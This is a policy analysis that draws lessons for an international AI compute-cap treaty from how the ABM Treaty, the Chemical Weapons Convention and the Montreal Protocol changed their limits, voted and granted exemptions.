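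The 1978 statement had taken effect immediately, and the Clinton administration at first described the new talks as another clarification. Many members of Congress considered the results an amendment, which would need the Senate's consent. In 1997 the administration agreed to seek that consent, partly to win approval for changes to an unrelated treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Clinton decided not to submit the agreements until Russia's parliament had approved START II, a treaty cutting nuclear weapons. The parliament did so in April 2000. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia also approved the 1997 agreements, but the US Senate never did.

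Many opponents of the agreements objected to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a whole, because they wanted a nationwide defence, and a vote on the agreements gave them a chance to attack it. The numbers were a smaller obstacle, since Congress had put the same 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres into a defence law for 1996. The treaty had no test for distinguishing a clarification from an amendment, so whether the agreements counted as one or the other depended on how much Congress trusted the administration. An AI treaty should list which numbers and definitions its commission can change alone, and national parliaments should approve that list when they ratify the treaty.

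President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later, on 13 June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. To withdraw, a country only had to state that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Bush publicly explained, in words quoted by Finke, that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks".

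A consensus body can sometimes reach a decision even when major parties disagree. The United States and Russia wanted opposite answers in 1993 and still reached a compromise, though it took nearly four years and a meeting of presidents. In the meantime each government judged its own weapons. The commission was powerless when a party denied the facts, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar, or no longer wanted the limits. Majority voting might have produced a ruling on the radar, but it couldn't have kept the United States in the treaty. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft would make its Council just as dependent on both governments continuing to want an agreement.

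## The Chemical Weapons Convention: lists of substances under a general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on a broad standard, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, but its drafters added lists of specific chemicals and a separate procedure for changing them. Its 193 parties run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each party has one vote in the OPCW's yearly Conference. The OPCW also has a smaller Executive Council and a technical staff under a Director-General.

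### The ban and the lists

Under the general purpose criterion in Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and law enforcement.

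The criterion covers compounds that nobody had invented when the negotiators finished, as well as ordinary ones such as chlorine, which water companies use everywhere and which is on none of the Convention's lists. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reports that an OPCW mission found chlorine had been used as a weapon in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, and that Syria and Russia reject the finding. The condition about quantities makes a false excuse harder to keep up, because a laboratory can plausibly claim to need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes.

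Inspectors use the lists, called schedules, to decide where to look. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 are for chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses, with the most widely traded ones in Schedule 3. Governments must declare facilities that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, and OPCW inspectors can visit them. A chemical on no schedule is not subject to these routine checks, but poisoning people with it is still illegal.

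Quantities and concentrations determine where routine checks begin. A government doesn't have to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The other schedules also have concentration limits, so a factory needn't report every mixture that contains a trace of a listed chemical. The general ban still applies below these cut-offs, and 100 grams of nerve agent is far more than enough to kill someone. By contrast, MIRI's draft makes training runs below 10^22 FLOP lawful.

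Publishing a list can also reveal secrets. By the 1990s Western governments knew about the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed, but kept them out of the negotiations, partly to protect their sources and partly because publishing the structures might have helped others make the agents. An AI treaty that listed forbidden training techniques would have the same problem, since developers could learn from the list which techniques work. MIRI's whitelist avoids this by naming only what is allowed.

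### Changing a list without ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has one procedure for amending the treaty and a quicker one for technical changes to its annexes.

| Step in a technical change | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Director-General evaluates the proposal | 60 days from receiving it |
| The Executive Council recommends adopting or rejecting it | 90 days from receiving it |
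| Any party may object to the recommendation | 90 days from receiving the recommendation |
| If a party objects, the Conference decides | Its next session |
| An approved change takes effect | 180 days after the Director-General announces it |

If no party objects, the Council's recommendation stands, and a new chemical can be on the list about 360 days after the proposal. If a party objects, the Conference can approve the change by a two-thirds majority. Abstentions don't count towards the total, according to the disarmament website The Trench. An objector can therefore delay a change and force a public vote, but can't veto it. Amending the treaty is much harder, because an amendment fails if a single party votes against it, and it takes effect only after every party that voted for it has ratified it.

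The drafters also decided in advance which changes could take the quicker route. All changes to the schedules qualify, but changes to the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another, never do. Changes to most other annex provisions qualify if they are purely administrative or technical, and the Conference rules on that if a party objects. The Clinton administration had no such list to cite when Congress decided that its missile-defence agreements were an amendment.

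### Adding the Novichoks

The schedules went unchanged for the convention's first 22 years. The first change followed an attack on 4 March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok agent. That June a woman in a nearby town sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same chemical, and died. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement.

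Two rival proposals for Schedule 1 followed. The dates below come mainly from two 2019 OPCW documents, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*.

| | United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
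| Executive Council | 14 January 2019, recommended by consensus | 25 February 2019, not recommended |
| Objection | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference adopts it | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, after changes |
| In force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The joint proposal named two large families of Novichoks. The Russian proposal had five parts. Two overlapped with those families, and a third added a single related compound. The fourth covered carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. Council members couldn't agree that the chemicals in the fifth part belonged in Schedule 1, so the whole proposal failed in the Council, but an objection from Burundi kept it under consideration.

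In April Russia offered to merge the two texts into a compromise. The sponsors of the joint proposal refused and insisted on separate decisions. Russia saw that the fifth part wouldn't win enough support and dropped it in September. The Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus with one fall of the gavel. The prospect of a vote seems to have helped produce the consensus, because Russia could neither block the joint proposal alone nor win approval for its own fifth part.

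Agreement was also easier because no government had to admit anything. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, points out that the new entries describe chemical structures and never use the word "novichok". The OPCW's scientists had reportedly found no peaceful use for these agents, so no industry stood to lose. Governments didn't have to declare sites they had already dismantled, and Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where Soviet chemists reportedly developed the Novichoks. A compute limit would rarely be this easy for everyone to accept.

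The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. It could have taken effect around October 2019, but Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months. If AI methods improved threefold a year, as in the earlier examples, a compute cap that took 600 days to change would by then allow the equivalent of about six times the original limit.

However, Novichok attacks remained illegal throughout those 600 days, although deadlock over the list delayed declarations and inspections. A general ban therefore has an advantage over a treaty made up only of numerical limits, which permits any method that stays under a cap until the parties agree to change the cap.

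Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that the new entries had a gap, because one of them named a single compound and chemists could make close relatives that were not on the list. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, apparently with an unlisted relative. Nvidia lawfully exploited a similar gap with the H20, whereas the poison was illegal even if unlisted. Kelle concludes that lists have built-in limits as a way of applying a general ban, and recommends that the parties reaffirm the ban itself. The OPCW can also prepare for chemicals it hasn't scheduled. Its Executive Council approved reference data on such chemicals for its analytical database in March 2021, according to the *Report of the Ninety-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2021).

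### Sedating a crowd

A general ban leaves harder questions about what counts as a permitted purpose. In October 2002, Chechen separatists took about 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces released a secret sedative, probably related to the anaesthetic fentanyl, then stormed the building and shot the separatists. The chemical killed more than 120 hostages, according to *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* (Crowley and Dando, 2024).

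The Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, but the negotiators left "law enforcement" undefined because they needed the ambiguity to reach agreement. Australia, Switzerland and the United States led a long campaign for a ruling. On 1 December 2021 the Conference decided, in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), that spraying these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that drugs like fentanyl, which doctors can use safely, may have a very low safety margin when sprayed. The dose varies across a room, people react differently, and the police need a quick effect.

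The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. China, Iran and Russia were among the ten.

Before the vote, the Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) objected that the text neither listed nor defined the chemicals. It argued that any chemical affecting the body involves the central nervous system in some way, so governments could accuse each other of almost anything. According to TASS, Russia's envoy later said the text might cover about 10,000 substances, many of them used in farming and medicine. China, Iran, Russia and Syria added in Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) that the decision amounted to an amendment, exceeded the Conference's powers and had no legal effect.

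The complaint about definitions is partly justified. Crowley and Dando welcome the decision but agree that it doesn't define its main term. It also leaves out gases, dart guns and drugs that act on other parts of the body. The warning about farming and medicine is weaker, because the decision concerns only aerosols in law enforcement and expressly doesn't affect other permitted purposes. The demand for a complete list fits badly with a treaty that has always covered unlisted chemicals.

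The decision's legal force is less certain. According to Quinn (2021), in *OPCW*, South Korea voted for it but said that it created no obligations and only stated a common understanding of the existing text. If so, no amendment was necessary, but it is hard to see how the vote could bind a state that had always read the text differently. An interpretation that every party shared would carry much more weight than one that ten rejected. If a government sprayed a crowd with fentanyl, most other governments would probably call it a breach, but the government could answer that it had never agreed to that interpretation.

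### From consensus to voting

The OPCW traditionally decided by consensus, but it has voted on several major questions since June 2018, when the Conference gave the organisation power to identify who had used chemical weapons.

| Decision | For | Against | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to identify attackers, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 77% |
| Budget, November 2019 | 106 | 19 | 85% |
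| Suspending Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 85% |
| Aerosolised drugs, December 2021 | 85 | 10 | 89% |

The figures for 2018 and for Syria come from The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* (2021). In March 2021 the Executive Council even voted on its own agenda and rejected a Russian addition by 18 votes to 5.

Opponents say this has politicised a technical body. Pakistan's ambassador argued in 2021 that decisions without consensus produce nothing but "politicization and hollow grandstanding". Nigeria suggested in 2019 that amending the convention would have been a better way to create the power to identify attackers. The votes did follow political alignments, with China, Iran and Russia repeatedly on the losing side.

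Richard Guthrie, who wrote the CWC Coalition's daily reports, replies that using a banned weapon is itself the most political act possible in arms control. A state that breaks the rules will never join a consensus against itself, so members can't enforce the ban if they insist on consensus. This seems right. The Soviet Union could block any finding about its Krasnoyarsk radar as long as it denied the facts, which was not a neutral outcome.

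The majorities are also less secure than they appear. If the 33 states that abstained on the motion about aerosolised drugs had voted no, it would have received 85 of 128 votes, one short of two-thirds. Some states abstained in 2021 because they objected to voting without consensus, so sponsors who force too many votes could lose a later one.

The 2019 budget vote came a day after the Conference added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 by consensus. The same governments agreed on which molecules were dangerous even as they disputed who had used them. Drafters of an AI treaty might therefore assign changes to technical limits and findings of guilt to different bodies, or at least to different meetings.

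### What a general ban on AI would need

A general purpose criterion for AI might forbid any system that someone builds or uses for a prohibited purpose, whatever the method. It could cover distillation, inference scaling and techniques that nobody has thought of yet. In the sample project, step C involves no training and so falls under none of the compute limits described so far, but a general ban would apply if the developer ran the student model for a forbidden purpose.

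A forbidden purpose would be much harder to prove for an AI model than for a chemical weapon. Investigators who find shells full of nerve agent can infer their purpose from the shells themselves. A general-purpose model has the same parameters whether its owner wants to write software or attack a power grid, and the owner can change plans without changing the model. Developers may also build something dangerous without intending to, which rarely happens with nerve agents. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by presuming a forbidden aim once a project exceeds the limits without authorisation, but the ban then depends on numerical limits again.

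The Convention's own wording suggests a better approach. It defines a toxic chemical by what the chemical can do, then permits it only for certain purposes. An AI treaty could similarly cover any system able to do certain things, such as design a biological weapon, and permit it only for listed purposes such as safety testing, so the holder would have to justify having it. However, chemists can measure toxicity far more reliably than anyone can measure a model's abilities, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Drafters would still need compute limits to decide which projects inspectors examine in advance.

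The condition about types and quantities could help with narrow systems. If a company says it is building a speech-transcription model and plans to use 10^25 FLOP, inspectors could reasonably ask why. The condition would help little with a company that openly wants to build a better general assistant, because any amount of compute fits that purpose.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the Salisbury poison within six weeks, but by then several people were in hospital. The general ban made the attack a crime but did little to prevent it. For an AI system that might escape human control, a finding after the event could be useless, so an AI treaty would depend more on its lists and inspections than the Convention does, and would need to update the lists faster. One option is to apply a recommended change provisionally during the objection period. An objecting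 state could still force a vote, but developers would have to report the new method in the meantime. The burden on them would be modest if listing a method only required a declaration, but heavy if it banned the method.

Developers would also need a way to find out in advance whether a project is lawful. Crowley and Dando complain that the OPCW has no dedicated process for implementing the 2021 decision. Russia's fear of arbitrary accusations would be more reasonable in AI, where most of the technology is civilian. A standing body could publish rulings on sample cases, gradually making the general ban more precise.

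Russia stayed in the Convention after losing these votes, but they did it little harm. It denied having the weapons and declared the decision on aerosolised drugs void. The United States or China would have far more to lose in a vote on which AI systems its largest companies may train. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, accepted binding votes on quantities that mattered to their industries.

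## The Montreal Protocol: limits tightened by vote, with exemptions on request

In 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. According to the law-journal article *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, the first text required developed countries only to halve, by 2000, their production of CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties later lowered that limit to zero from 1996, with a few exceptions, and no country had to ratify the change.

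### How the parties change a number

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties change how much of a listed chemical each country may produce or consume. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and they must try for consensus before voting. If it comes to a vote, a change needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice, unless they choose another date.

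Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this rule with the double majority, according to a text published by the Ozone Secretariat. An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing power would resemble the older rule, and any state with more than half of the members' AI chips would have a veto.

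The whole procedure takes at least a year. Changes agreed in November 1992 bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Including the notice period, they took about 16 months. If AI methods improved threefold a year, as in the earlier examples, a compute cap that took 16 months to change would by then allow the equivalent of more than four times the original limit.

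In 1990 the US Congress defined the Protocol in domestic law as including any adjustments the parties adopt. This avoids the kind of argument over Senate consent that kept the missile-defence agreements of 1997 from taking effect.

### The 2007 acceleration

Seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 adopted adjustments to the protocol. The 2007 adjustments concerned HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs and had replaced them in many refrigerators and air conditioners. The table combines the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* with a comparison by the industry body EFCTC.

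| | Before 2007 | After 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, cut by 2010 | 65% | 75% |
| Developed countries, phase-out | 2030 | 2020, with 0.5% for servicing old equipment until 2030 |
| Developing countries, baseline | Use in 2015 | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Developing countries, freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries, cuts | None before 2040 | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025, 97.5% by 2030 |
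| Developing countries, end of all use | 2040 | 2040 |

Under the old schedule, a developing country could have kept using HCFCs at its full 2015 level until 2040. It would also have gained by using more in 2015, because that year's use set its limit. The new baseline was still two years away when the parties chose it, so countries still had some incentive to raise their use in the baseline period. An AI treaty that gave states quotas for computing based on past use should base them on a year that is already over.

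The parties made this change by consensus, and they seem never to have forced an adjustment through by vote. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged agreement, but money clearly helped. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), a daily news service's summary of the talks, records that China raised the lack of alternative technologies and the economic cost, while Brazil said a faster phase-out depended on sufficient funding. In the final decision, the parties promised developing countries enough money to cover all their agreed extra costs.

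The timetable also keeps limits tightening when the parties are deadlocked. The treaty already sets the date of each reduction, so a government that wants to keep a looser limit has to persuade the others to change the schedule. An AI treaty could copy this with a cap that falls by two-thirds each year, which would offset a threefold yearly improvement without a vote. The drafters would probably guess the rate wrong, but the parties could adjust it later.

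### Where the vote stops

The parties can use Article 2(9) only for chemicals the treaty already covers. To add a new one, they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties needed an amendment to cover HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), negotiators reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after seven years of work. The amendment took effect in January 2019 and requires most developed countries to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, so the amendment seems to be working, but the parties took about nine years from the start of negotiations to bring one new class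 of chemicals under control.

The same restriction could cause trouble in an AI treaty. If the text covered only training compute, the parties could lower the cap by vote, but they would need an amendment to limit inference or distillation. As developers shift effort between methods, the parties would have to use the slow amendment procedure for the most important changes.

Drafters could reduce this problem by listing the other methods from the start, even with limits too high to restrict anyone. The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, agreed in Kigali, similarly lists many HCFCs without a figure for their warming effect and treats the figure as zero until the parties supply one by adjustment. An AI treaty could give a teacher's compute a weight of zero at first and let the parties raise it later. This wouldn't help with methods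 the drafters hadn't thought of.

### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, but the parties could grant exemptions for "critical uses". A country applying for one had to show that it had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that existing stocks couldn't meet the need. A committee of the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reviewed each request and made a recommendation, and the parties then decided.

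The United States asked to use 39% of its 1991 level in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), which comes to about 10,000 tonnes. Other countries thought the exemption was meant for small, exceptional uses. Talks broke down in November 2003, and the parties held an extraordinary meeting the following March. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) describes rumours that the United States might leave the treaty.

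At that meeting the parties accepted the panel's recommended amounts for every country except Spain, which got its amount changed. The United States received 8,942 tonnes, about a tenth less than it had asked for, according to India Environment Portal's *Disruptive US* (2004). The United States and the European Community negotiated the other main terms. They limited exemptions to one year, although the Americans had wanted several years, and capped new production at 30% of the 1991 level, with the rest to come from stocks.

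In November 2004 the parties granted another American request and raised the exemption to 37% of the 1991 level, according to Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004). The figures below, which include such additions, come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

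| Year of use | US request (tonnes) | Parties granted (tonnes) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 89% |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 91% |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 86% |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 86% |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 81% |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 100% |

The United States asked for about 3 tonnes for 2017, received nothing, and has not applied since. Across all developed countries, requests fell from 18,704 tonnes for 2005 to 2.85 tonnes for 2025, all for a Canadian strawberry nursery. Twenty years after the deadline, the exemptions had shrunk almost to nothing but had not ended.

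### Did the experts restrain the bargaining?

From 2005 to 2016 the parties granted about 88% of what the United States asked for, so American exemptions fell mainly because the country asked for less each year. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* attributes the decline partly to new alternatives on the market. The yearly review probably helped too, since it made the government justify each remaining use again. The 88% figure shows the panel's influence only indirectly, because it compares requests with the parties' decisions and leaves out what the panel recommended.

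The United States doesn't seem to have got much better treatment than others. By the same calculation, Japan received about 90% of its requests and the European Community about 77%. The lower European figure may reflect weaker applications, or the Community's own preference for strict limits.

The applicants knew more than the panel did, and when the panel's committee couldn't verify a claim, it gave the applicant the "benefit of the doubt". Lobbyists also approached the committee directly. At the March 2004 meeting, the California Strawberry Commission asked for a change to its proposed exemption, and the committee appeared to support the change. After the European Community objected, the committee said there had been a misunderstanding. Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned that accepting the panel's figures so fully might encourage governments to move their political arguments into the committee.

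The rule about stocks most clearly tested whether the criteria could restrain a powerful applicant. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the country's exemption for 2005, yet the parties still allowed thousands of tonnes of new production. The panel notes that companies own these stocks privately and may hold them for other purposes, so not all of the stock was available to the farmers who needed it. Even so, it is hard to believe that the United States needed so much new production.

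The experts seem to have trimmed the largest claims and set the range within which governments bargained, but they didn't decide how strict the system would be. Their work was still useful because, without the panel, the parties would have had to negotiate more than 140 requests for 2005 with only the applicants' own evidence.

### How much of this would work for AI

Carve-outs for safe AI applications, such as those in MIRI's draft, would face the same imbalance of information, because the developer would know much more about its model than the reviewers. Reviewers should therefore refuse any request they can't verify, and keeping exemptions short would also help. However, a mistake could do more harm than it did with methyl bromide, because a single exemption for a dangerous AI model could cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent. A bad decision about methyl bromide only added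 some damage to a large existing problem, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin said the 2005 exemptions might have no major effect on the ozone layer.

The chemicals were also easier to give up. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*, the parties recognised that feasible alternatives existed for most uses of methyl bromide, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. A company that wants to build the most capable model has no equivalent substitute, although existing models or narrow systems could meet many of its customers' needs. The Protocol's fund, which helps developing countries pay for the change, will need an estimated $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported. Compensating AI companies for the models they are barred from training could cost far more.

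Finke contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the fast, exponential development of AI. A procedure that takes a year or more is therefore much better suited to protecting ozone than to regulating AI.

The voting rule would be the hardest part to transfer. The Protocol classes China as a developing country and the United States as a developed one, so each has a single vote in a large group whose other members could outvote it. Neither is likely to accept being outvoted on limits for its leading AI companies. Negotiators could put the leading AI states in one group and everyone else in another. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, giving each a veto, as in MIRI's draft. In a group of five, a majority of three could outvote either country, but the United States and China would have to agree to admit the other three members.

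The Protocol pressures reluctant states by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. An AI treaty could similarly ban chip exports to outsiders, but this would put little pressure on the countries that design and make the chips.

Binding votes might be more acceptable for the limits that matter least to the leading companies, such as the lowest limit in MIRI's draft, which is also where deadlock does the most harm. The United States and China could accept a double-majority vote on that limit and keep their vetoes over the main cap.

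## Other AI treaty proposals with adjustable definitions

Several other proposals for an international AI agreement let yearly conferences, expert boards or national testing institutes change the agreement's limits later. The proposals rarely specify how these bodies would vote, although the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both set out voting rules in detail.

### A cap with a yearly review

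Miotti (2023) drafted a similar treaty two years before MIRI in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose for its cap. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could achieve about as much as 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, so the same limit had become much looser.

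The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the higher threshold. They would also negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could adjust both thresholds and lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The articles on revision contain no voting rule and don't make clear whether the yearly conference can change a threshold or only discuss it. If the parties never agreed on the agency, 10^24 would probably stand until they amended the treaty.

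Miotti's text separately bans human-level AI and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. This resembles the general ban on chemical weapons and could cover a dangerous model trained below the compute cap, but somebody would have to decide which models qualify.

The cap applies to possessing and using a system as well as developing it. Many public models already exceed the cap, so anyone who had downloaded one would have to delete it. This requirement is more protective than MIRI's limit on retraining such models, but much harder to enforce.

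Miotti also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers often train models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A developer could claim that such a training run uses no FLOP as the treaty defines them. Other governments would presumably reject this claim, but MIRI's rule about equivalent operations avoids the dispute.

### Exempting an international laboratory

Some proposals would let a joint laboratory exceed the limit that binds everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several. One would create a "Multinational AGI Consortium" to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Another would let a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" work above 10^23 FLOP, with a complete ban above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

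Miotti's treaty doesn't mention the consortium, and one reader of the treaty argued against adding it. The cap exists because nobody, including an international laboratory, knows how to build more powerful systems safely. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, states will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might not be safe, the laboratory could lose control of its model as easily as a company could. The reader also thought that people would accept a ban without exceptions more readily than one that exempts a favoured group.

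Defenders of a joint laboratory usually argue that it would have no competitors. Finke notes that companies which say they want to slow down feel unable to, because others would overtake them, whereas a single project could spend more on safety. But he warns that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member state. The lack of competitors would probably make the laboratory more careful, but it wouldn't answer the reader's main point, because a careful laboratory could still lack the knowledge it needs. An exemption with its own upper limit, as in the second proposal, is easier to defend than an open-ended one.

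### Thresholds that move every day

An outline posted on an online forum is more specific about how limits should change. It sets two thresholds for the size of a "compute graph", meaning all the computation that goes into a run. Above the "Frontier" threshold, inspectors must watch the run as it happens. Above the "Horizon" threshold, the run is forbidden by default.

The inspectors must have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They get a fixed share of the run's compute to test for dangerous capabilities, and they can pause the run if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal.

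| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Raising both thresholds slightly every day | Nobody, because the schedule is in the rules |
| Lowering a threshold after a discovery that saves compute | A neutral international board of experts, by a fast formal vote |
| Allowing a run above the Horizon threshold | A supermajority of the board, plus every party's representative |

The daily rise is meant to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. However, better methods already loosen a fixed limit, and the schedule would loosen it further. If the Horizon threshold rose by about 0.19% a day, it would double in a year. If methods also improved threefold that year, the threshold would in effect allow six times as much as at the start. The board could correct this by voting for reductions, but if it deadlocked, the limit would keep loosening, whereas the Montreal Protocol's limits tighten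 by default.

Negotiators could keep the gradual schedule but lower the threshold over time instead of raising it. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold that halved each year would still let the most capable permitted models improve as if their compute had risen by half. Developers would avoid the sudden jump, and the board would need to act only when progress differed from the forecast.

Under the outline, no government could veto a reduction. This makes it stronger than MIRI's thirty-day emergency power, because a single government can restore the old limit after that power expires. The outline would also move the political fight to the choice of board members. The United States and China would be very unlikely to leave their companies' largest projects to a board without first agreeing on its members.

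The outline also weights each operation by its precision. An 8-bit operation counts as 1, a 16-bit operation as 1.2 and a 32-bit operation as 1.3. For the same number of operations, a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would reduce the count by only a sixth. The weights are negotiable, and the outline suggests basing them on experiments that compare the perplexity of models trained at each precision.

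### Counting a model's ancestors

The outline's most unusual rule is that a developer must count all the computation in a run's history, including the training of any base model and of any model that may have generated some of the training data. The rule also covers those models' own ancestors.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill. If so, much of a distilled model's capability comes from its teacher, the model it was distilled from, which is a good reason for a limit to count the teacher too.

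In step A of the sample project, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, as under the American laws. In step B it would be

8 × 10^23 + 5 × 10^26 ≈ 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP,

plus the compute for generating the teacher's outputs. That is more than 600 times what MIRI's draft counts for the same student, and about 60 times what the tenfold correction for distillation would give. The developer could no longer get a powerful student under the cap by training a teacher first.

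The drawback of this rule is that it also applies to almost everyone else, because much recent text on the web comes from language models. A firm that trained a small spam filter with 10^20 FLOP on recent web pages would have to count the training compute of every model that had written one of them. Its total could easily exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the count would no longer distinguish the filter from a frontier model. The firm couldn't calculate the total anyway, because it wouldn't know which models wrote the pages or how much compute their training took.

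Under the outline, a developer who starts from random numbers and trains only on data that provably existed before September 2021 doesn't have to count any ancestors. That date is more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so little of the data would come from capable models. But a coding assistant trained this way would have no information about software released after the cutoff, and a medical model would miss years of research. Recent text wouldn't qualify even if the developer had carefully checked that humans wrote it.

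A less strict version would count each ancestor's compute in proportion to its share of the training data. Even then, if only 1% of a student's data came from the teacher in step B, the teacher would add 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's cap. To keep the student under that cap, the developer could take at most 0.04% of the data from the teacher.

Drafters would also have to decide how to count an ancestor that two teachers share. If the rule adds up each teacher's full history, the shared ancestor counts twice. With two teachers per generation, all descended from one original model, that model would count 2^*n* times after *n* generations. The rule should count each run once, so regulators would need a register that identifies each run.

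A full lineage count is therefore a poor basis for a ban. It would work better as a reason to inspect a project, and drafters could limit it to models that a developer deliberately used as teachers or starting points. Inspectors would have to judge what was deliberate, but they could at least look at the training data and ask the developer.

### Safety institutes as judges

Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty", which relies mainly on judgement. Models above a compute threshold would be audited, and would remain legal unless the audits went badly. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. They could also add measures other than compute. The treaty would cover civilian and military models, with no exemption for an international laboratory.

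The institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make sure its development paused.

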